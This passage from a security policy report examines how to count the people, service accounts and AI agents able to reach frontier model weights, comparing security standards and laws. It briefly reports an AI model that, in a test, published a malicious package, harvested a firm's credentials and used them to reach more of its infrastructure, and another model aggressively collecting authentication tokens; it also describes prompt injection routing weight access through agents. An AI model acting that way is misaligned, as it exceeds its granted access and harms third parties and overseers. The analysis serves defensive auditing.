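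Six people add little to a count, but the group is likely to grow because Anthropic wants several evaluators with this level of access. It already works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture on more limited terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

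Evaluators working inside a developer could also check its own count against the permission records and publish the result without naming anyone. It is less certain how much of their evidence the public would see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers, but a headcount alone would be very unlikely to do that.

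### Employer or capability

A developer can draw the boundary of its count around its own employees, or around everyone who is able to get the weights. Suppose one rents all its machines from a single cloud provider, and the following people have some connection to them:

| Group | People | Able to copy the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's employees with root | 40 | Alone |
| Contractors on the same on-call rota | 8 | Alone |
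| Provider's engineers who can change the hypervisor without approval | 3 | Alone |
| Provider's other hypervisor engineers | 60 | With one colleague |
| Technicians who can enter the building | 900 | Not even with one accomplice |

Counting by employer gives 40 people. Counting everyone who can act alone gives 51, or 111 if one accomplice is allowed. Counting everyone who can get near the machines gives 1,011, about 25 times the first figure. Much of the difference between Habryka's two estimates for Anthropic came from the same choice of definition.

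Counting only the developer's own employees is practical, because the developer can check the number against its records and can screen, train and dismiss the people counted. The count also helps in judging how the developer manages its staff. But it is a poor measure of the risk of theft, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit anyone with access, whoever employs them. The developer could also lower the count by outsourcing. If it moved 20 of its 40 administrators to a contractor, the count would fall by half, even though the same people kept the same access.

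Counting by capability avoids this but requires information the developer lacks. In the example, the developer can identify 48 people who can act alone from its own records. Only the provider knows about the other three, and it has good reason to keep their names secret, since a list of engineers who can change a hypervisor unaided would be valuable to spies targeting any of its customers. Independent audits of cloud providers help only a little, because they typically test whether the provider reviews and removes access as it promised and don't tell customers how many people have it.

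A developer could ask each supplier how many people have access, under an agreed definition, instead of asking for their names. The count would have to include the supplier's subcontractors. If the supplier refuses, the developer can publish its own figure as a minimum, such as "48 people, not counting the staff of our cloud provider". If the developer uses three providers, that figure would leave out three groups of unknown size, any one of which could give a thief access to the weights.

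Adding up developers' counts would overstate the number of people with access across the industry, because some outside staff would be counted several times. The three engineers who can change the hypervisor unaided could reach the weights of every developer that rents the same type of machine, so each developer should include them in its count.

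## Service accounts, deployment pipelines and AI agents

On an ordinary day, few of the people counted so far read the weights themselves. Software does, using accounts that don't belong to any individual. RAND notes that frontier models usually have to be available online at nearly all times, so a serving machine must be able to load the weights whenever it starts. If a developer has 200 groups of serving machines and each group restarts once a week, software reads the weights 10,400 times a year, while employees might read them a few dozen times.

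A list of who can read the weights may therefore contain no people. This can be good for security, because a program that does one fixed job is easier to monitor than a person with read access, but people still write that program and can change it.

### From a code change to loaded weights

Suppose an engineer improves the program that serves a model. A deployment pipeline, which is a chain of automated steps, then puts the new version into service:

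1. A colleague approves the change, and the engineer merges it into the shared code.
2. A build server notices the change. It downloads the code, along with any outside software packages the code needs, and builds a new image.
3. The build server tests and signs the image, then stores it with the other approved images.
4. A deployment account tells the scheduler to start the new image on the serving machines.
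5. The program starts under a service account, the loader. It fetches the encrypted weights and asks the key service to decrypt the data key.
6. The program decrypts the weights and puts them into the accelerators.

The storage log shows only that the loader read the file. But the engineer in step 1 helped decide what the program does with the decrypted weights in step 6. Someone who can edit the build server's instructions, or choose which image the deployment account starts, has similar power.

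Confidential computing doesn't remove these people from the count, because the pipeline produces the program that the hardware protects.

### Turning accounts into people

To count the people who have access through software accounts, an auditor can trace the permission graph backward. For each account that can get a usable copy of the weights, the auditor counts everyone who can act as the account, change the code it runs, or change its permissions. If another software account can do any of these things, the auditor traces that account in the same way, and continues until only people are left.

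For an account a, let A(a), C(a) and P(a) be the people who meet each of the three conditions. With n accounts, the count is

N = |H(a₁) ∪ H(a₂) ∪ … ∪ H(aₙ)|, where H(a) = A(a) ∪ C(a) ∪ P(a)

The union signs ensure that each person counts once, however many routes they have.

Software can't type a password or touch a security key, so its credential is sometimes stored in a file or on a settings page. Anyone who can read that credential may be able to act as the account. Many clouds avoid this by issuing short-lived credentials to approved machines. The auditor should then look for people who control those machines or decide which ones are approved. The people who can change an account's code include those who write the program and those who edit its configuration and build instructions.

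Suppose a company's permission list for its weights contains three service accounts and no people. The loader serves customers, the tester runs automated tests on each new checkpoint, and the copier sends the weights to new data centers.

| Account | Can act as it | Can change its code | Can change its permissions | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | 12 | 25 | 4 | 36 |
| Tester | 8 | 20 | 4 | 28 |
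| Copier | 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The entries in the middle three columns add up to 86, but many people appear more than once. The same four administrators control the permissions of all three accounts. Five of the people who can act as the loader also write its code, and the same is true of four people for the tester and three for the copier. All six of the copier's engineers also work on the loader, and the three people who can act as the copier can also act as the loader. Counting each person once gives 60 engineers.

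All 60 can act alone if one engineer can change the code without approval. If every code change needs a second engineer's approval, and approvers catch bad changes, the 36 people whose only route is through code need an accomplice. The count is then 24 if access means being able to act alone, and 60 if the definition allows one accomplice. In either case, the company could truthfully say that no employee has permission to read the weights.

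The company may also find that an account doesn't need to read the weights, for example if the tester can do its job by sending questions to a running model. Removing the tester's read access would take 24 people off the total of 60, although none of them would lose a permission under their own name.

### How many software accounts there are

Reliable public figures on software accounts are scarce, and many of the available figures come from companies that sell tools for managing these accounts. No frontier developer is known to have said how many of its software accounts can read its weights.

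According to the security vendor Adaptive Security, the consultancy Gartner expects a typical Fortune 500 company to go from fewer than 15 AI agents in 2025 to over 150,000 by 2028. A ten-thousand-fold rise in three years is a bold forecast. It also covers agents rather than accounts, and one account can run thousands of agents.

The evidence on excess rights is also limited. Parisel's study covers a single Azure installation, so it can't show how common escalating permissions are elsewhere. A developer would learn more by comparing the permissions of each of its own accounts with that account's logged activity.

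### A breach through an automatic scanner

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one test Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public site where programmers share Python packages. The model wrongly treated the exercise as a simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

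One of the 15 belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the package sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up. The model then used those credentials to reach more of the company's infrastructure. It had not attacked the scanner directly and had no information that it existed.

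A permission list for the scanner would not have included Mythos 5 or anyone else who could upload a package to PyPI. The rule for software accounts would count all of them, because they could change the code that the scanner ran. A build server that automatically fetches outside packages has a similar weakness, and the program it builds may later decrypt the weights.

A developer can't usefully count everyone who publishes software, but it can keep its own reviewed copies of the packages it uses and make the build server take packages only from there. The count of people who can act alone then includes the employees who approve new versions instead of the outside publishers. Anthropic lists poisoned packages among the threats its development process is designed to resist, along with AI agents that an attacker has taken over or misled.

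### What agents do inside a developer

An AI agent is software that lets a model choose its next step, such as running a command or editing a file. Agents now do much of the work of producing the weights. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's October stock-market filing. The filing doesn't define a contribution or make clear how much of the code went into use without human changes. Claude also helps to run experiments, process training data and review code.

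Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. It said Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at a time. Anthropic said it screened every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. That comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions, but it's unclear how many, if any, involved the weights.

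These figures measure work rather than access, since an agent can write a lot of code without being able to load a model. But they suggest that an auditor who looks only at what people do by hand will miss most of the activity in a modern pipeline.

Agents' access has also grown. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now "routine". An account with enough rights to take down a service may well be able to copy the weights the service uses, though the two abilities are different.

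### The credentials agents hold

In April 2025 Jason Clinton of Anthropic predicted that AI employees with their own corporate accounts and passwords were about a year away. Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025) reported that he saw unsolved problems in securing those accounts and deciding what network access to give them.

Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes two ways the company now runs AI agents. Some agents, such as those that sort support tickets or review code, run under a single-purpose service account with no human identity attached. Others run under an employee's own credential, such as an agent that someone uses on a laptop.

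Microsoft faced a similar choice with its Azure SRE Agent, which helps keep cloud services running. Jaloza (2026) writes in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that standing credentials let an agent work independently but increase the risk, while human review makes it safer but less independent. Microsoft put the controls in the software around the model. Human review also has limits. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent approved about 93 percent of the agent's permission requests.

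Another precaution is to keep credentials out of the agent's sandbox, the restricted space where it works. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that credentials which never enter the sandbox "can't be exfiltrated". But if a service outside the sandbox uses a credential whenever the agent requests it, the agent may still be able to do harm with that credential, much as an employee can have weights decrypted without holding the key.

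An agent may also end up with credentials that nobody meant to give it. NDTV quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 showed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal pilot use. An agent that collects tokens, which are temporary credentials, can do more than its own account permits. An auditor should therefore check which credentials an agent can find as well as those it was issued.

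### Three ways to count an agent

Suppose an AI agent diagnoses faults on a developer's serving machines, using an account that can act as the loader. The agent is meant for twelve on-call engineers, who can already act as the loader, but it takes requests in a chat channel open to 150 employees, including those twelve.

| The agent counts as | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Its intended users | 12 | 0 |
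| A separate identity | 12 | 1 |
| A route open to anyone who can instruct it | 150 | 0 |

Counting an agent as its user makes sense when the agent runs under one employee's credential and takes instructions only from that employee. Even then, the agent may make a theoretical route to the weights practical. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has no access to email but finds it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. An employee might hold a similar combination of permissions for years without noticing that it gave them a route to the weights. If the definition counts only people who could reach the weights within a certain amount of effort, a capable agent can bring that employee into the count without any change in permissions.

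Treating each agent as a separate identity makes the logs easier to follow, because a reader can tell whether a person or an agent acted, but it works badly as a headcount. A developer with 30,000 agents could give each one an account or run them all under one, so the same work could add 30,000 to the count or one. Many of those agents may also run the same model, so if one can be misled into copying the weights, the others probably can too.

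A list of agents is still useful to anyone who worries that a model might take its own weights or sabotage its developer. The developer should publish this list separately from the access count, because an access count is a number of people.

The third method applies the rule for service accounts to agents, with instructions in place of code. It suits agents like Anthropic's Claude Tag, which teams use in shared workspaces such as Slack. In the example, it adds 138 employees to the count who have no permissions on the serving machines.

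Whether all 138 people belong in the count depends on what stops the agent from copying weights when they ask. If the surrounding software prevents it from doing so regardless of what anyone writes in the channel, none of them gains access through the agent. If only the model's own judgment stops it, a cautious auditor should include them all, because people do sometimes get models to carry out improper requests. Testing the agent with such requests would help, but a few dozen refusals wouldn't prove that it always refuses.

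Agents can also weaken the approval of code changes. Suppose one of the 36 engineers in the earlier example who could reach the weights only by changing code tells an agent to write a malicious change, and the agent submits it under its own account. If the software lets that engineer approve the change because the two account names differ, the engineer has satisfied the two-person rule alone. The number of people who can act alone then rises from 24 back to 60. To prevent this, the software has to treat whoever instructed the agent as the author.

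The third method is the best of the three for counting people, but it requires a record of where each agent gets its instructions. The record has to include the documents and web pages the agent reads, because an attacker can plant text in them that the agent mistakes for a request (prompt injection). If an agent that can copy the weights also reads email from outside the company, anyone who can email it might be able to get the weights through it. The developer should then remove the agent's access to either the weights or outside email, because no count could include everyone who might email it.

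## Definitions of privileged users in security standards and AI rules

Security auditors were counting people with special access, whom they call privileged users, long before model weights became a concern. A developer that has passed an ordinary security audit probably has this count on file. It is not a reliable count of who can access the weights, because most definitions of a privileged user describe administrators, and many people with access to the weights are not administrators.

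Four roles show how the definitions differ:

- The storage reader can download the weights file, which the storage service decrypts automatically.
- The cluster administrator can start a program with full rights on any machine in the cluster.
- The researcher submits jobs that load the weights, with no limit on their output.
- The data-center technician can open the racks without an escort but has no login.

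The first three can each take a usable copy alone. The technician ordinarily can't.

### NIST: people who run the security

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes two widely used sets of security controls. SP 800-53 is a large catalogue for federal systems, and SP 800-171 is a shorter set for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Both define "privileged user" in almost the same words. *Privileged user*, an entry in NIST's online glossary, defines it as someone trusted "to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users are not authorized to perform".

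The examples of security functions in NIST's SP 800-53 include creating accounts, setting permissions and choosing which events to log. Guidance for US defense contractors, which Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.7* appears to reproduce, describes privileged functions as typically involving the control, monitoring or administration of a system. The cluster administrator clearly qualifies as a privileged user. The storage reader and the researcher don't, because downloading a file and running a job are ordinary uses of a computer, even when the file was very expensive to make. The technician has no account. NIST covers technicians in a separate control, which requires an organization to keep a list of people authorized to enter the building.

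Among the ten employees from the section on storage and keys, Hana, Lena, Noor and Omar can change the rules for the file, the key or both, so NIST's definition gives four privileged users. But five employees could get a usable copy on their own. The list of four includes Omar, who couldn't, and leaves out Jia and Kofi, who can download the weights today.

The same NIST glossary defines a broader term, *privilege*, which covers any right that gives someone access to "an otherwise restricted object, state, or resource". All ten employees hold a privilege in that sense, though only four are privileged users. One developer could report "people with privileges" and another "privileged users", and both could cite NIST while counting different groups.

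A third entry, NIST's *privileged access account holder*, falls somewhere in between. It comes from NIST's guidance on security training and gives "special access to software applications" as an example of a security-relevant function. A researcher with special access to the job scheduler might just fit. These account holders must take extra training and sign an acceptable use policy, so an auditor could check the headcount against the signed forms.

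One definition of "user" that NIST lists covers any entity, "human or machine", that logs in under its own identity, so a report on users may include service accounts and AI agents.

### ISO and the payment card industry: anything out of the ordinary

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard that companies most often use to get their security certified. Its 2022 edition says that privileged access rights "shall be restricted and managed". The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, describes these rights as allowing activities that "typical users or processes cannot perform". It gives system administrators as an example, but the activities don't have to concern security. Someone who can only read the weights file could therefore count as privileged, if few other people at the company can read it.

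The word "typical" can make the count of privileged users fall when more people gain the ability to take the weights. Suppose 500 people at a developer work on models, and 30 of them may run jobs on the weights. Most users can't do this, so an auditor could reasonably call the 30 privileged. If the company then lets all 500 run such jobs, doing so becomes typical, and the number of privileged users falls to a handful of administrators. If access among Anthropic's technical staff is as broad as Greenblatt suspected, this definition would exclude most of them.

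The glossary of PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, defines a privileged user as "any user account with greater than basic access privileges" and adds that the extent of those privileges varies a great deal between organizations. The number of privileged users therefore depends on what counts as basic. The definition also counts accounts rather than people, so an engineer with three privileged accounts could be counted three times.

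*Defining privileged access* (2022), a post on a personal blog, points out that a common definition of privileged access relies on "sensitive operations" and "elevated entitlements," neither of which has a clear meaning. Anthropic's phrase about systems that process model weights was unclear in the same way.

Other parts of PCI DSS suit weights better than its definition of privileged users does. Card numbers, like weights, are valuable to a thief who can copy them. Only the responsible administrators may query stored card data directly. Everyone else must use an application, much like RAND's idea of narrow interfaces for researchers. Companies must also restrict access to encryption keys to the fewest custodians necessary, and those custodians must formally accept the responsibility. A developer that did the same would already have a list of people with key custody.

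### NERC: electronic access, physical access and usable information

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory security standards for the power grid. One of them, CIP-004, requires a utility to authorize each person who has "electronic access" or "unescorted physical access" to its more important control systems. The utility must check each person's criminal history over the previous seven years and confirm every quarter that everyone with active access has an authorization record. When someone is dismissed, the utility has 24 hours to remove their ability to get in.

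Of the four established approaches, only this one puts the technician and the administrator under the same access program. It applies whether or not a person has more privileges than a typical user, and it counts a contractor with a login the same way as an employee.

The group is too broad to use as a count of possible thieves, since it includes operators who can only view a status screen and technicians who can only replace a fan. It also leaves out escorted visitors, on the assumption that the escort would notice something wrong. An escort who doesn't understand the work may not notice, and Microsoft's digital escorts typed in commands they didn't understand.

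NERC has a narrower rule for sensitive information about these systems, such as network diagrams. Since the version of CIP-004 that took effect in January 2024, a person has access to this information only if they have "both the ability to obtain and use" it. Someone who can download an encrypted file but can't decrypt it therefore doesn't have access. NERC made the change partly to let utilities keep encrypted information with cloud providers.

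The obtain-and-use test suits a count of weight access almost exactly, but the rule covers only "provisioned" access, meaning access that results from specific actions taken to provide it. Of the ten employees, Jia and Kofi clearly have provisioned access. Hana, Lena and Noor don't, because nobody has yet given them all the permissions they need. The count is therefore two instead of five.

The next table applies each definition to the four roles. "Depends" means that the answer turns on what the company considers normal.

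| Definition | Storage reader | Cluster administrator | Researcher running jobs | Data-center technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, privileged user | No | Yes | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 27002, privileged access rights | Depends | Yes | Depends | No |
| PCI DSS, privileged user | Depends | Yes | Depends | No |
| NERC, electronic or unescorted physical access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NERC, able to obtain and use information | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |

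The administrator and the researcher are marked "probably" in the last row because a company gives them their rights for other work, and auditors could disagree about whether doing so also provisions access to the weights.

### RAND's sensitive interactions

RAND defines sensitive activities rather than privileged users. Its second-level "sensitive interactions" include direct access to the weights, changes to security-related code and settings, and "code that can access the weights". Anyone allowed any of these interactions belongs in the count.

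RAND's wording about code includes researchers, whom NIST's definition misses, and the engineers who write the program that serves the model. RAND doesn't specify whether this means running such code or changing it. The distinction matters little for researchers, who usually do both, but an employee who only presses a button to start an approved test might be included only if running the code is enough.

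RAND describes sensitive interactions slightly differently at the third level. There they include changing the weight interface's code in any way and getting at the weights directly, but not simply running the model. Employees who only chat with the model therefore don't count.

The definition sets no numerical limit at the second level. Only relevant employees may have access, but RAND takes that to include the full relevant development team, which could be hundreds of people at a large company. The caps of 100, 50 and 20 start at the third level.

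A developer that meets the second level should nevertheless find it easy to produce a count, and a company that claims this level but says it doesn't know how many people can reach its weights is hard to believe. RAND expects the developer's security team to track which individuals, devices, services, roles and processes have access to which resources, and to remove unnecessary permissions frequently. The system must also record every sensitive interaction in a log that nobody can edit. The access records would support an eligible count, and the log would support an active count.

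The definition does not include technicians. RAND covers them under physical security, and the second level requires guards and a rule that only authorized people may enter. A developer that keeps its weights in a standard cloud provider's data centers automatically meets this requirement, so it never has to find out how many technicians there are.

RAND comes closest to effective access in a rule on suppliers' security at its third security level. The rule applies if a supplier's employees, code or services "could access" sensitive materials, whether or not the developer meant them to. Another rule at that level bars third-party services from having access to the weights. The same level permits cloud storage, so "access" in this second rule presumably means more than holding the encrypted file.

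RAND's third level also calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171. A developer that adopts both will have one list of privileged users and another of people allowed sensitive interactions. The first list is likely to be much shorter, so publishing it as a measure of who can reach the weights would be misleading.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. The people who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet those duties.

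In the security appendix of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain read or write access" to unreleased model parameters or to the systems that manage access to those parameters.

Those two additions cover most of the people whom other definitions leave out. "Might reasonably obtain" covers an engineer who could request temporary access or reset a colleague's password. Including the systems that manage access adds the people who write the rules for storage and keys. Nine of the ten employees would need a background check, including all five who could take the weights without help. The exception is Marco, who can use the key but not read the file, and even he would count if using the key service amounts to access to a system that manages access.

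The group still includes people who couldn't steal the weights. Some can alter the weights but not copy them, and including them makes sense for background checks because they could sabotage the model. Others are researchers who can't extract enough output to steal the weights. The word "reasonably" is also open to interpretation. A technician who handles only encrypted drives probably doesn't qualify, but one who works on running machines might.

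Under the Code, companies are to limit the size of a second, narrower group, the people who have "non-hardened interface-access" to the parameters. Hardening means measures such as output limits, so this group is roughly the researchers and engineers who could take a copy with their normal tools. It is probably the best single group to count for a published figure, but the Code sets no maximum and doesn't require companies to publish the number.

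Companies must also explicitly authorize the "software and persons" that need access, and check the authorizations at least every six months. They must keep a registry of every device and location that stores the parameters. An auditor could use these two records to count the people with access and the copies of the weights. The Code also applies its background check rule to outside evaluators who get access.

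| AI-specific wording | Storage reader | Cluster administrator | Researcher running jobs | Data-center technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, sensitive interactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU Code, background checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on "reasonably" |
| EU Code, non-hardened access | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably not |

Under the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a company must protect a model until it publishes the parameters for download or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. As open models improve, a developer's older models will become exempt, and the Code would no longer require a list for them. That seems right, because few people would steal a model that is worse than a free one.

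Before putting a model on the market, a company must send the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, a report on the model's risks and the measures taken against them. The report could include the number of people with access to the weights, but neither the reporting commitment nor the security appendix requires it. The Code treats the number of end users and business customers as a possible source of risk. It also lists theft of the model as a possible source, but doesn't mention how many people could steal it.

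### State laws and NIST's AI overlays

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties include employees, so a developer can't comply by discussing only outside hackers. But the law doesn't define who has access or require developers to report how many people do. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect their security.

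Under the law's reporting rule, unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone doesn't meet that part of the definition.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader rule. Reportable incidents included theft of the weights or unauthorized access to them, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The act doesn't define a person with access or require a headcount either.

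NIST's AI "overlays", described in an August 2025 concept paper, could be more specific. They adapt the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to particular uses, and one is for AI developers. An overlay would keep the catalogue's definition of a privileged user unless NIST changed it. The catalogue also leaves blanks for each organization to fill in, such as which roles may hold privileged accounts. An overlay could fill in that blank to cover anyone who can run unrestricted code on the weights, though the concept paper proposed no count of privileged users.

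### The White House commitments

The federal government has focused on what models can do. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA agreed to in September 2026: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The controls concern models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The word "access" appears in this account only in the statement that companies should ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

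In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the five commitments in the White House's statement mentions weights or the people who can access them. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

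The minimum standards could still cover access, because the companies will have to decide what counts as a technical safety control. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticizes the accord for letting companies define the scope of their own oversight. A company that did not want an auditor to count its insiders could leave them out of the standards. Amazon and Microsoft, which both host Claude, are not among the six companies, so they might have no equivalent auditor even if Anthropic's is thorough.

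A separate federal program could add people to the count. A June 2026 executive order allows developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that this access is subject to protections, including some against insider risk. If the government receives a copy of the weights, the count should include the officials and contractors who can access that copy.

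The rules for these reviews are not public. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that submitted models are to be held in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that employees' access to the models would be limited. Fortune takes this to mean that a company's staff could be restricted from using their own model during the review. The reported wording could also mean that staff would be kept away only from the copy under review, which would affect a very different number of people.

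### Which template fits weights best

NERC's standard is the best starting point among the established ones. It identifies individuals, including contractors, and covers both logins and physical entry. Because the list is checked quarterly, a count can be tied to a specific date. The standard also tests whether a person can both obtain and use the information, so someone who can copy an encrypted file but not decrypt it does not have access.

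Its weakness is the word "provisioned", which leaves out people who haven't been given access but, in the EU Code's words, "might reasonably obtain" it. A developer could keep one list of everyone who can obtain and use a copy of the weights, or might reasonably gain that ability, including through systems that manage access. It could check the list every quarter and mark the people whose access is non-hardened. For the ten employees, the list would include at least the five who can act alone. It would grow toward ten if the developer thought it reasonable to expect two of them to work together.

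None of these texts settles that last choice. PCI DSS and RAND both have rules that require two people to act, but no definition here specifies how many accomplices a person may need and still be counted, or how much of the weights they must be able to copy.

Each text also applies to one organization at a time. A cloud provider and a developer may each keep a good list of their own privileged users without anyone combining the lists or removing duplicates. Either list can also include software accounts without naming the people who control them.

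None of these standards, codes or laws requires developers to disclose publicly how many people have access to their weights, but several require records that could be used to calculate the number.

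## One invented company counted under successive definitions

Every figure for this company is invented. The company has 3,000 employees and one secret model, which is the size of Kimi K3 and runs on rented machines. The company wants to publish the number of people who can reach the model's weights.

### From 15 people to 1,833

Forty employees can read the stored file and 25 can decrypt it. Fifteen can do both, so 50 people have at least one of the two permissions. The company could report any of these four numbers as its count of people with "access to the stored weights", but only the 15 with both permissions can download a usable copy today.

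Twelve administrators can change the permissions, so each could give themselves any permission they lack. Four of them are already among the 15, so adding the other eight brings the total to 23, which we call the narrow count. RAND's third security level allows up to 20 people to make copies, so counting the eight extra administrators puts the company over that limit.

The other routes bring in many more people:

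| Route | People who have it | Already counted | New | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read and decrypt the stored weights | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Can change the permissions | 12 | 4 | 8 | 23 |
| Root on machines that load the weights | 180 | 20 | 160 | 183 |
| Can run their own code on the weights | 600 | 100 | 500 | 683 |
| Can change deployment code | 400 | 250 | 150 | 833 |
| Eligible for temporary root | 220 | 120 | 100 | 933 |
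| Outside staff | 900 | 0 | 900 | 1,833 |

The first 933, almost a third of the staff, are employees who could each get a copy of the weights without a colleague's help. This count assumes that nothing limits the output of research jobs and that neither changing deployment code nor getting temporary root requires a second person's approval.

The last row uses a looser test, counting everyone with any access path, however weak. This adds the 900 outsiders who work for the cloud provider and other suppliers, most of them technicians who couldn't copy the weights without a lot of help. The resulting total of 1,833, which this report calls the broad count, is about 122 times the first figure in the table. That is a wider gap than the one between Habryka's two estimates for Anthropic.

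The second column adds up to 2,327, but 494 of those entries are repeats. The company can exclude the repeats only by comparing lists of names.

The "new" column also depends on the order of the rows. Deployment code seems to add only 150 people because 200 of the engineers who can change it were already counted as researchers. If the company put deployment code first, it would add 350 people and the researchers would add 300. The total at that point would still be 833, but readers might judge the importance of each route differently. A more useful figure is the number of people who would leave the count if the company closed a route.

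### Two new controls

The company first imposes a two-person rule on storage, keys and permissions. None of the 23 can get the weights alone by those routes, so the narrow count falls to zero. But 20 of the 23 also have root access to machines where the weights are already decrypted. If the other three have no other route, the broad count falls by three, to 1,830.

Next, the company limits the combined output of all research jobs to 14 GB a year. If the smallest useful copy is a quarter of the weights stored at four bits each, or 350 GB, sending one out would take 25 years even if every researcher helped. The limit applies to all 600 researchers, but 100 of them were already in the count by other routes, and 200 of the other 500 can also change deployment code. The remaining 300 drop out, and the broad count falls to 1,530.

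| Controls | Narrow count | Employees, all routes | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23 | 933 | 1,833 |
| Two-person rule | 0 | 930 | 1,830 |
| Two-person rule and output limit | 0 | 630 | 1,530 |

This calculation assumes that all 120 people counted before the temporary-root row have another route, such as standing root or deployment code. If 40 of the 300 researchers could also request temporary root, only 260 would leave the count.

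The output limit removes 100 times as many people from the broad count as the two-person rule does, but it does not change the narrow count. A company that publishes only the narrow count would get no credit for the output limit.

The company should probably next require a second person to approve changes to deployment code. Of the 400 people who can make those changes, 350 don't have standing root. Up to 120 of those 350 might be eligible for temporary root, so the requirement would remove between 230 and 350 people from the count.

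### Lowering the number without lowering the risk

The company could cut its narrow count from 23 to three in an afternoon by removing storage and key permissions from the 20 people who also have root. This may be sensible, but all 20 could still copy the weights from a running machine.

The company could also take the count on a weekend and suspend temporary root until Monday, which would leave 100 people out of the total. Or it could move 150 of its 180 administrators from standing root to root on request, with automatic approval, and announce that the number of people with standing root had fallen to 30.

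The hardest trick to spot is starting from an inflated figure. If the company publishes 2,327 in the first year without removing the repeats, and 1,833 in the second after removing them, it can report a 21 percent fall even though nobody has lost a permission.

Something similar happened at the US National Security Agency (NSA), though apparently because of poor record-keeping. In 2012 and 2013 a contractor took about 1.5 million sensitive documents from its systems. The agency responded with 40 security projects, including one to reduce the number of privileged users. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General later examined seven of the projects and reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

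The NSA had recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013. The inspectors asked repeatedly for the number of privileged users before and after, but officials couldn't document either. They said the original figure came from a manually kept spreadsheet that the agency no longer had. *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* notes that the inspectors' report doesn't explain how the spreadsheet went missing.

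The NSA had removed privileged access from a group of users and made them apply to get it back. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, this finally gave the agency a baseline, but the agency reported that baseline as a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

The agency did much the same with the people allowed to move data on removable media. Its list had become corrupted before the breach, so officials estimated the old total and told everyone to reapply. They treated the number of applications as a reduction from their estimate and marked the project complete. That number also rose over the following year. The inspectors warned that one person could hold both kinds of access and be counted twice.

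NSA officials replied that they had needed to act quickly after the breach. The inspectors accepted this and agreed that the agency had reduced some of the risk from insiders. Security may therefore have improved even though nobody could support the figures.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, says the company has cut the number of accounts, both people's and software's, that can always get into the machines holding its weights or its customers' data. It gives no figure for before or after. The claim combines people with software and weights with customer data, and it leaves out anyone who can request access. Our invented company could make the same claim after deleting 50 unused service accounts, even if all 1,833 people kept their routes. There is no sign that Anthropic did only something like this, but outsiders can't tell how much its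 cut achieved.

### Lowering the risk without changing the number

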